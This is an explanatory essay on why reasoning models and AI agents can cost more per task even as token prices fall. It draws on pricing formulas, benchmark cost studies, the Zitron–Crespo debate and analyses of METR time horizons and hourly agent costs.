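# Why reasoning models and AI agents may cost more per task even as token prices fall

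## How can a task cost more when tokens cost less?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text as tokens, which are often only part of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge by the token, and their list prices per million tokens are higher for output, the text the model generates, than for input, the text the customer sends. Running a model after it has been trained is called inference.

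List prices for a given quality of answer have fallen quickly, by about tenfold a year according to the venture investor Guido Appenzeller (2024) in *Welcome to LLMflation*. Customers' bills have nevertheless risen, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*. Some critics conclude that AI is not getting cheaper to run. Their opponents answer that it is, and that people are buying more of it. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use "cost of inference" to mean the price of a token, the bill for a task, a company's total yearly bill or the provider's spending on hardware.

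### What goes into the bill

Two changes in how people use models increase the number of tokens per task. One is the reasoning model, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before its answer. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024. At the launch, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers could not see these reasoning tokens but paid for them as output, and that OpenAI suggested budgeting for around 25,000 of them. OpenAI still bills reasoning tokens as output, according to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*.

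The other change is the agent, a model that runs in a loop. It calls a tool such as a file editor or a web search, reads the result and decides on the next step, often dozens of times per task. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software usually resends the whole history at every turn. Providers reduce the cost of this with prompt caching, in which they reuse the work already done on repeated text and charge a fraction of the input price for it.

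The charge for one attempt at a task, the cost per task, is then a sum:

cost per task = (input tokens × input price) + (cached tokens × cache price) + (output tokens × output price)

A cut in list prices shrinks the prices in this formula. It does nothing to the quantities.

Suppose a provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A customer who sends a 1,000-token question and gets a 500-token answer pays about one cent. If a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens in response to the same question, most of them hidden, the customer pays about eight cents.

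Now give an agent a job that takes 40 turns. It starts with 10,000 tokens of context (instructions, tool descriptions, some code), and every turn adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return the rest. The model reads 10,000 tokens on the first turn, 12,000 on the next and 88,000 on the last. That comes to 1.96 million input tokens, against only 20,000 of output. Without caching the job costs $6.18. With caching, the customer pays the full input rate once for each new piece of text, 88,000 tokens in all, and the cached rate for the other 1.87 million. The bill drops to $1.13. (Some providers also charge for writing text into the cache, a fee that the example ignores.)

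| | New input tokens | Cached input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Cost after a tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | $0.01 | $0.001 |
| Reasoning reply | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | $0.08 | $0.008 |
| Agent, no caching | 1,960,000 | 0 | 20,000 | $6.18 | $0.62 |
| Agent, with caching | 88,000 | 1,872,000 | 20,000 | $1.13 | $0.11 |

After a tenfold cut in every price, the cached agent run still costs about 11 times what the chat reply cost before the cut. Prices would have to fall more than a hundredfold for the agent run to cost a cent.

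Long jobs are disproportionately expensive because the model rereads everything that came before on each turn. With *N* turns, a starting context of *C* tokens and *a* tokens added per turn, the model reads *NC* + *aN*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens, so input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Extending the example to 80 turns increases input from 1.96 million tokens to 7.12 million and nearly triples the bill with caching, to $3.19.

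Providers charge for failed attempts too. The cost per completed task is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes, so if the agent that costs $1.13 per attempt succeeds half the time, each completed task costs $2.26 on average.

### How well the example matches real use

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026), a study from the computer maker Lenovo, analysed 151 runs on seven benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. It found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of a reasoning run, and more than 99% in several runs of leading models. The share is probably lower in ordinary use, where people want a page of text back, because the benchmarks used single questions, many with very short answers. The share also depends on settings. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from "high" to "xhigh" on a set of hard science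 questions increased the share from 76.7% to 85.5% and accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

With agents, the main cost shifts to input. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as coding agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and input drove the cost even with caching. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one model whose bill they broke down, rereading cached input was the largest item at every stage of the work. It is also the largest item in the worked example, at 56 cents of the $1.13, followed by output at 30 cents and new input at 26 cents. The factor of 1,200 is not a price rise for the same service, because repairing a program is more work than chatting about one.

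A model with a lower price per token can cost more on the same task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models in pairs across nine sets of tasks, and in 21.8% of the comparisons the model with the lower list price cost more to use. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved a competition problem about lottery odds in much the same way, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Gemini 3 Flash therefore cost about 2.5 times as much, despite its lower list price. When the researchers set the cost of reasoning tokens to zero, 70% of the price reversals disappeared.

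### Zitron's argument

Ed Zitron, a writer known for attacking the AI industry, argued in an August 2025 issue of the newsletter Where's Your Ed At that AI costs were not falling. The issue is a polemic, but it contains a serious argument.

Zitron distinguishes the price of tokens from the cost of producing them. The price is whatever OpenAI or Anthropic decides to charge. The cost is what the provider spends on chips, energy and operations, and outsiders know very little about it. A price cut therefore doesn't show that the cost has fallen. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model almost immediately after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, and Zitron interprets the cut as a response to a competitor.

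He then turns to Appenzeller's figure of a tenfold yearly fall in price, which comes from comparing GPT-3, the best model available in 2021, with a small 2024 model that gets the same benchmark score. Most paying users want the current best model, and according to Zitron, new models cost about as much per token as the old ones did. If the price per token of the best models holds steady while reasoning makes each request use many more tokens, the bill for using them must rise. Zitron relies on other people for evidence that these premises are true.

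The headline figure, a tenfold rise in two years in what applications spend on inference, comes from *Future AI bills of $100k/yr per dev*, a post by Ewa Szyszka for Kilo, a company that makes a coding assistant. The evidence is thin because the post gives no data set for the figure, and the nearest support is that the rival tool Cursor had introduced a $200 subscription, where $20 used to be the default. Kilo was also competing for users whom Cursor had begun to throttle. Szyszka accepts that "raw" inference costs fell tenfold a year. Her claim is about what applications spend, but Zitron presents it as a claim about the cost of inference itself.

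Theo Browne, who runs T3 Chat, a service offering dozens of models, described a case in which Grok 4's reasoning mode used 603 tokens to produce two words. In Birchtree's *The cost to run LLM-powered apps is getting out of hand*, an app developer describes the same experience. Grok 4 was cheaper per token than Claude Sonnet 4 but cost much more to use.

Ethan Ding's essay "tokens are getting more expensive", which *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) quotes at length, gives the fullest version of this argument. Ding argues that nearly all demand moves to the best model as soon as it comes out, and that a request which once returned 1,000 tokens now returns 100,000. A 20-minute research run cost about a dollar at the time. Ding expected agents that could run for 24 hours by 2027, which would cost $72 a day per user at the same rate, and concluded that no flat-rate subscription could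 survive. This extrapolation assumes that frontier prices stay the same and that people will want agents running all day.

Christopher Mims made the argument in the *Wall Street Journal* shortly afterwards, in an article also published abroad as Mims (2025), *Cutting-edge AI Was Thought to Get Cheaper. It's Costlier Now*. Zitron cited it within about a week in *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*. Mims gave rough token counts, reproduced in a blog post, JL (2025), *As AI Gets Smarter, It Is Becoming More Expensive Rather Than Less*: 50 to 500 for a simple chatbot answer, 20,000 to 100,000 or more for complex code, and 100,000 to a million or more for an agent with many steps.

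Frontier token prices were about the same in mid-2026 as in 2023, but they fell sharply in between. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while Chen and colleagues list the later GPT-5.2 at $1.75 and $14. *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, by the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), traces flagship prices down and then up again, and reports that Anthropic was charging $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Newer models also don't always use more tokens. Tunguz repeats Anthropic's figure that Claude Opus 4.5 needed 76% fewer tokens than the cheaper Sonnet for the same result, which more than made up for its higher price.

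A reasoning model generates one continuous sequence of tokens, with the intermediate steps first and the answer at the end. Each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. Zitron also gets this mechanism wrong, writing that these models break a prompt into parts and then run inference on each part. OpenAI's guide has the phrase "breaking down the prompt", which may be where he got the idea, but the phrase describes the content of the reasoning, not a series of separate runs. If Zitron were right, the customer would pay for pieces of input repeatedly. In a single reasoning reply, the customer pays for the prompt once, and all the extra tokens are output. Something closer to his description does happen in agent systems where one model assigns parts of a job to others. His conclusion still holds, because reasoning does generate extra tokens.

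### Crespo's reply

In *Is the “cost of inference” going up or down?*, David Crespo answers Zitron by comparing inference to televisions. Televisions have been getting cheaper for decades while people spend more on them than ever, and nobody concludes from this that the cost of televisions has gone up. A household that paid $500 for a set in 2015 could pay $500 again in 2025 for a much better one, or buy two smaller ones for $600.

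Crespo distinguishes four quantities. The price per unit may hardly change while the price for a given quality falls a lot, and spending per household and total spending across all households can both rise at the same time. For AI, these correspond to the price of a token, the price of a given level of performance, spending per user and total spending by all users. Someone who had a worthwhile use for a model a year ago can now get the same result for much less, pay the same for a better one, or pay more for something better still. Many choose to pay the same or more, and they also find new uses, so one would expect bills to rise.

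Crespo is right that the price of a given level of quality has fallen, and Zitron partly concedes this by allowing that old models may have become cheaper. Crespo also disputes Zitron's view that all recent gains come from using more tokens, because newer models beat older ones even with reasoning switched off.

His further claim, that users choose to pay for more reasoning, is only partly true. He writes that nearly every reasoning model lets the user turn reasoning off or down to a minimum. The developer at Birchtree knows several others who stay with an old, very cheap Gemini model because it is good enough, which is some evidence that users can choose a cheaper option. But Wani and colleagues could find no non-reasoning version of the current Gemini models to test. Habit also affects which model people use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a woman who works with large corporate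 customers and sees many of them use Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models, for everything, including emails.

Buying an agent's work also differs from buying a television because the buyer doesn't know the price in advance. Bai and colleagues found that token use on the same problem could differ by as much as thirty times between runs. When they asked the models to forecast their own token use before starting, the forecasts were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. Spending more also doesn't reliably improve the result. When Wani and colleagues raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from "high" to "max" effort on the hard science questions, accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

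Crespo's distinctions still hold. He uses them to argue that companies can earn a margin on growing token use, which is a separate question from whether the cost has gone up.

### Three measures of cost

"The cost of inference" can mean many things, so the rest of this discussion uses narrower terms. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price of a given level of performance at a given date, which Crespo calls the price for a given quality. In a chart that Mims printed, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that this price was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Those estimates are for prices per token, so if the cheaper model needs more tokens to reach the same score, the price of the result has fallen by less than the price per token.

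Frontier cost is the cost of running the best-performing model available at a given date. Zitron and Ding mostly discuss this cost. It can rise even as the price of a fixed level of capability falls sharply, because the best model and the work it does keep changing. Both measures are based on what customers pay. The provider's own cost is hard to infer from list prices.

The cost ratio is the inference cost of a task divided by the cost of paying a human to do it. It matters because a bill may be higher only because the job is larger. If an agent spends $10 on work for which a person would charge $500, the ratio is 2%. If a later agent spends $100 on a job for which a person would charge $10,000, the bill is ten times as high but the ratio falls to 1%. If a person would charge only $1,000 for the later job, the ratio rises to 10%.

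## Has the cost of completing a task gone up?

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen several-fold a year, even counting the extra tokens that newer models use, but the cost of running the best available model has risen over the same period. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured both trends with the same data.

### The same score for less money

The researchers, who work at MIT, estimated what it would have cost to run a benchmark on a given model at a given date. They used Epoch AI's records of how many tokens models use on its benchmarks. They took prices from the Internet Archive's copies, dated April 2024 to November 2025, of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and lists what providers charge. They multiplied tokens by the lowest available price to get the cost of one run through the benchmark, and counted each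 price change as a new data point. Unlike Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which used prices per token, this one measures the total cost of a run.

For each benchmark they then fitted an equation:

log(cost of a benchmark run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score is the logarithm of its odds, which are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The important number, β₂, is the yearly change in cost among models with the same score. For their main estimate, the researchers left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, because a customer comparing models wouldn't buy it.

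| Benchmark | Data points | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (mock papers for a school mathematics competition) | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, based mainly on science and mathematics questions. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, is the closest of the three to work that people pay for, but its result comes from only 13 data points, so it is compatible with both a 32-fold fall and a price rise. When the researchers put the excluded models back in, the yearly falls shrank to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold.

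These figures are still prices, and Zitron objected that a price cut doesn't show a fall in the provider's cost. Prices for open-weight models partly address this. Any company can download and host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. Among the best-value open-weight models, the price of achieving a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME. After allowing for cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. But the result depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, the fall on GPQA-Diamond was only 1.2-fold, and the interval around that figure includes no fall at all.

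### The best model for more money

The cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year across the three benchmarks. These growth rates are rough because the data contain only seven record-setters on GPQA-Diamond and five on each of the other two.

The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of using the best model rises. Suppose the best model scores 60% on a benchmark and costs $100 to run. A year later, another model scores 60% for $20, while the new best model scores 80% and costs $300. A customer who is satisfied with 60% now saves $80, while one who always buys the best pays $200 more.

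Even at the slow end of both ranges, as in that example, the best model costs 15 times as much as one that matches last year's best. At the fast end, with a 10-fold fall and an 18-fold rise, it would cost 180 times as much. The last few points of accuracy can take far more inference. In an illustration by Gundlach and colleagues, prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so achieving the record score costs ten times as much.

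Across all the models in the paper's data, whatever their scores, the cost of running the benchmark stayed roughly flat on SWE-bench Verified and rose on GPQA-Diamond. Developers have spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning.

### Did the progress come from spending more?

Zitron argues that recent gains come from using more tokens. In a related test, Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores improved each year, first overall and then with the cost of the benchmark run held fixed. If all the progress came from higher spending, the second estimate would be zero.

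They measured progress in log-odds. A model that gets half the questions right has odds of 1 to 1. A gain of 1.30 in log-odds would multiply those odds by *e*^1.30, or about 3.7, and raise the score to 79%. A gain of 0.68 instead would roughly double the odds and raise the score to 66%.

| Benchmark | Yearly gain in log-odds | Yearly gain at fixed cost | Score a year after 50% | Same, at fixed cost |
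|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 79% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 75% | 71% |
| AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 93% | 90% |

About half of the progress on science questions came with higher spending. On software and mathematics, more than four fifths of the progress remained when cost was held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that these two subjects gained more from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes on practice problems and doesn't directly make it more expensive to run. The software figures are again uncertain, because the standard error on the 1.10 is 0.57, far larger than the difference between the two estimates. Among the seven record-setting models on GPQA-Diamond, holding cost fixed made no difference to the trend, though seven models are too few for a firm conclusion.

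The test is about money, whereas Zitron's claim is about tokens. When token prices fall, a fixed budget buys more tokens, so some of the progress at fixed cost may still come from longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison using FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting reached the same score with about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost around three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Zitron's claim is too strong, although higher spending did accompany a good part of the gains on science questions.

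### How far list prices can mislead

Token use also differs greatly between models on sale at the same time. Chen and colleagues found that one model could use up to ten times as many reasoning tokens as another on the same question. Across their nine sets of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527, although Gemini's list price was 78% lower. In their most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, but the comparison isn't fair because Haiku had its reasoning switched off. On the same benchmark, Gemini cost about six times as much as GPT-5.2, which was also reasoning.

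Even the same model's cost on the same problem varies from run to run. The researchers ran three models on AIME problems, six times per problem. On average, the longest run on a problem used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the worst case 9.7 times as many. This variation averages out over hundreds of questions, but someone who compares two models on a handful of prompts can easily pick the more expensive one. These tests date from early 2026 only, so they can't show how task costs have changed over time. They do show that list prices alone aren't enough to work that out.

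### What agents cost per task

Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question. Some of these tokens were wasted. Across each agent's four runs on a problem, ranked by cost, accuracy improved slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents more often reopened and re-edited files.

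Failed attempts tend to cost more. Agents generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that no model solved than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and around 2 million for Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model. The agents apparently had no reliable way to recognise when they couldn't solve a problem and stop. Token use also corresponds poorly to human effort. Of the problems that experts thought would take a person less than 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

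*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent source on costs in dollars. It tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that involved finding and combining information from files, databases and documents, and priced the runs at October 2026 list prices. It also tested orchestration, in which a planning agent divides the job among specialist agents and a verifier checks their results.

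| Model | Average score, single agent | Cost per task, single agent | Cost per task, orchestrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | $8.46 | $4.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.8% | $0.60 | $1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.3% | $1.49 | $1.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.6% | $0.39 | $0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.4% | $0.34 | $1.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | $0.095 | $0.60 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 14.9% | $0.055 | $0.10 |

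A customer who moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra would have paid 89 times as much per task. List prices rose at most fourfold between the two, so the rest of the increase comes from token use. But GPT-5.4 cost so little partly because it answered 24% of the questions without using any tool to look at the data. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost as well as GPT-6 Astra for about a fourteenth of the cost, so a customer who moved to it from GPT-5.4 would have paid about 6 times as much per task.

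Dividing cost by score gives a cost per completed task of about $12 for GPT-6 Astra and 87 cents for Opus 5.5. These figures are rough because some of the tasks award partial credit. Costs also differ widely from the average depending on the kind of task. On KramaBench, a set of questions about folders of messy files, GPT-6 Astra cost at most 43 cents per task, judging by its token counts.

Orchestration was worth paying for with only some models. GPT-5.5 often replied without looking at the data, and orchestration raised its score from 21% to 58%. The cost per completed task rose from about $1.60 to $2.70. Allowing the single agent to make as many calls as the orchestrated version, or forcing it to use a tool before answering, closed at most 37% of the gap in scores.

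For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 together, orchestration multiplied cost by 4.0 and raised scores by 23 points, averaged over all the set-ups in the study. For Gemini and GLM, it multiplied cost by 2.3 and raised scores by about 2 points. With orchestration, the three strongest models scored 5 points lower on average and cost 1.7 times as much, even though GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 became cheaper when orchestration was the only change.

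Agents spend a lot on rereading their own history, so Sourati and colleagues also tried replacing it with a short summary. This raised costs by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, because the model had to rewrite its summary after every step and output tokens cost more than input tokens. GPT-5.5's cost rose from $0.34 to $2.67 per task because it kept rechecking answers it already had.

### Falling costs in 2026

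Later estimates suggest that the price of a fixed level of capability has kept falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price fell 13-fold a year overall, 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents.

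The price of a given score falls fastest at first, at a rate of 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and 32% a quarter two years later. At the initial rate, a customer who can wait three months might pay about a third of the launch price. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with yearly falls of 31-fold in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before rivals catch up.

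OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 show the cost of using frontier models rising while the price of a given level of capability fell. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the model, launched in early September, scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Astra used fewer tokens but cost more per task because OpenAI had set its list price 2.5 times higher. On coding, however, it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost.

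Later that month, OpenAI released a model that came within a point of GPT-6 Astra on the index and cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra in November at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI charges a fifth as much per token for GPT-6.2 Sol as it did for GPT-6 Astra at launch, so most of that saving comes from lower token prices. How much of it reflects lower production costs is unknown.

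### What benchmarks leave out

Nearly all the evidence for falling costs comes from benchmarks, which may exaggerate the fall for two reasons. First, test questions or close copies of them can end up in a model's training data (contamination), so a small, cheap model can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Second, developers train some small models to imitate the output of larger ones (distillation). Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A cheap model that matches last year's best model on a test may therefore do worse than that model on unfamiliar work.

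GPQA-Diamond is a particular worry because both Gundlach and colleagues and Roodman and Bye rely on it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the Intelligence Index because the best models had nearly saturated it, and gave more weight to private test sets, which are harder to game. The same revision added long office projects with thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, which uses the older index, puts that model's cost at $1.67 per task. By the end of September the figure was $3.26. The model's list price hadn't changed, but the tasks had become longer and harder. Customers who give their agents bigger jobs will also pay more per task, even if list prices stay the same.

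Benchmark costs also exclude the work people do around the model. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real projects need retries, checks and someone to approve the result, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Suppose a person whose time costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking an agent's work. If the agent's bill drops from $1 to $0.10, the total falls only from $11 to $10.10.

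## Do rising inference costs change forecasts of AI progress and compute?

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate a chart from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. The chart tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons on software tasks grew exponentially, from a few seconds for GPT-2 to a few hours for the best models by late 2025. The chart doesn't show how much it costs to run the models on these tasks. If new models can complete longer tasks only at a far higher cost, an agent that can do a month's work might arrive when the trend predicts but be too expensive to use.

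### Ord's hourly cost

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, proposed a way to check:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon ÷ that time horizon

The hourly cost is the cost of running the model divided by the hours a person would take to do the same job. If a model costs $20 to run on a job that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

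Ord used a METR chart that shows how the time horizons of several models grow with the amount they may spend per task. METR's total spending on each model couldn't answer the question, because METR lets models run until they stop improving and often well beyond. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord found the cheapest such line that touches the curve and called the point of contact the "sweet spot". Doubling the spending more than doubles the time horizon before that point and less than doubles it afterwards. Ord put the "saturation point" where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth, so that 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

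| | Point on the chart | Hourly cost | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | Best rate | $120 | |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 | $525 |

On these figures, GPT-5 cost about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

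The dollar figures for OpenAI's models are doubtful because METR estimated them from the prices of o1, an expensive earlier model. Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower and therefore warned against relying on the comparison with human wages. The chart also covers only a few models. It shows that models with longer horizons cost more per hour, but Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date, so the claim that costs rise over time is an inference.

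### Larger tasks or more spending per task?

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) applies the idea behind the cost ratio to new models. He distinguishes bills that rise because the jobs are larger from bills that rise because the model costs more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Only the second kind of increase brings AI closer to the point where hiring a person is cheaper.

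Greenblatt expects a model's costs to grow in proportion to task length up to some limit, beyond which extra spending achieves less and less. Better models would mostly raise that limit. Greenblatt illustrated this pattern with invented data and suspects it held in 2025, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on much higher spending relative to human cost.

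Ord replied in the comments that the real curves start out even better than Greenblatt supposed, with the time horizon in some of them growing as the fifth power of spending or faster. But even when a new model beats an old one at every budget, its sweet spot can have a higher hourly cost. Greenblatt answered that METR had drawn the curves by cutting agents off early, so they don't show the best each model could do on a small budget. An agent that leaves part of the work until its budget has almost run out will look useless at every lower budget. Ord accepted the point, which weakens the original analysis because the sweet spots and saturation points all come from those curves.

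In the comments on the version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published on its blog, a reader proposed a simple test based on doubling times. For a task at a model's time horizon,

cost ratio = cost per task ÷ (time horizon × human hourly wage)

If wages stay the same, the ratio rises only when cost per task doubles faster than the time horizon. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, so that it is eight times as long after a year. If cost per task doubles every six months, it rises fourfold over that year and the ratio halves. If cost doubles every three months, it rises sixteenfold and the ratio doubles.

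### What METR's data show

Another commenter replied with a link to a detailed reanalysis of METR's data, also on Redwood's blog. The reanalysis estimated the cost of each run from its token count and looked at successful runs on tasks close to each model's time horizon. These runs typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend from one model to the next.

The author then calculated how fast time horizons would have grown if companies had capped spending at a set fraction of the human cost. A success that went over budget counted as a failure. Horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at 1/32 of the human cost. With a required success rate of 80% instead of 50%, they doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

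Ord's method gives a different answer because of how METR calculates the time horizon. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of all lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. A larger budget lets GPT-5 finish some tasks of 4 to 16 hours, and those successes raise the whole curve. Ord then divides the budget needed for these long tasks by a horizon of under two hours. In the reanalysis, GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of 1.6 hours, or over $6 an hour. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, or roughly $1 an hour. According to the reanalysis, Ord's method overestimates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. With updated prices, even his method gives $5 to $59 an hour, well below the $120 for a human engineer.

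The reanalysis's 3% ratio covers only successful runs, but half the attempts fail at a model's 50% time horizon. If failures cost the same as successes, a company pays for two attempts per completed task on average, and the ratio is about 6%. Failures may well cost more, since Bai and colleagues found that coding agents generally used more tokens on problems they couldn't solve. If a failure costs three times as much as a success, the ratio is 12%.

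The spending caps limit this problem. If an agent stops at 1/32 of the human cost and succeeds half the time, each completed task costs at most 1/16 (about 6%) of the human cost, including failed runs. Including failed runs in the main analysis raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models, so it didn't produce an upward trend either.

The prices are also estimates. METR's data include only a total token count for each run, so the author applied the average of the input and output prices. This probably overstates agents' costs, because most of the tokens they use are input, and many of those are cached. However, the estimates were close to METR's exact figures for the few tasks that had them.

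Like most benchmark costs, the 3% leaves out human checking, which has to be repeated with every retry. Suppose a person would charge $100 for a task, an agent costs $3 per attempt, and checking an attempt takes a tenth as long as doing the task, so each check costs $10. At a 50% success rate, the agent needs two attempts on average, which cost $6 for the model and $20 for checking. Retrying helps only if failures are partly random. If the agent always fails on the same half of the tasks, a company pays $3 for every task and another $100 for a person to do each one the agent fails, an average of $53 before checking.

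These objections mostly concern the level of the ratio. Omitted costs could account for the flat trend only if they had grown faster than human costs from one model to the next. The reanalysis is better evidence about the trend than Ord's chart because it covers more and newer models and uses the cost of individual runs.

METR (2026) has since discussed ways to account for spending when measuring ability. One is a score that subtracts cost from the value of the result. Others measure how much performance improves with more spending. One of these is elasticity, the percentage gain in performance from 1% more spending. At Ord's saturation point, the elasticity of the time horizon is 0.1.

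### Does reinforcement learning make the costs permanent?

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but the longer outputs cost money each time the model is used. If a model needs 30 times as much inference to reach its best scores, every use at that level costs 30 times as much.

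Developers can't keep multiplying the length of outputs, which matters for forecasts of AI progress. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributes more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to extra thinking time, and says analysts came to expect slower progress once they saw that repeating the gain would require building many more chips.

Ord also estimated how much reinforcement learning improves performance by itself, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a mathematics test, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, developers would need another hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much in all, to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

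Epoch AI agreed that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely through longer outputs, but considered the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. OpenAI's charts contain few data points, and the company had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. Training methods have also improved. In one much smaller comparison, added training raised scores more than twice as fast under a newer method as under an older one. The estimate is very sensitive to such changes. If o1's training curve had been twice as steep, 100 times as much training would have matched 100 times as much inference.

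Epoch AI also objected that the cost of longer outputs is temporary, because the price of a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example, a programming job that AI can first do for $50,000 could cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. If a person would charge $5,000, companies would have to wait one year for AI to match that price, or about 17 months if prices fell 5-fold a year.

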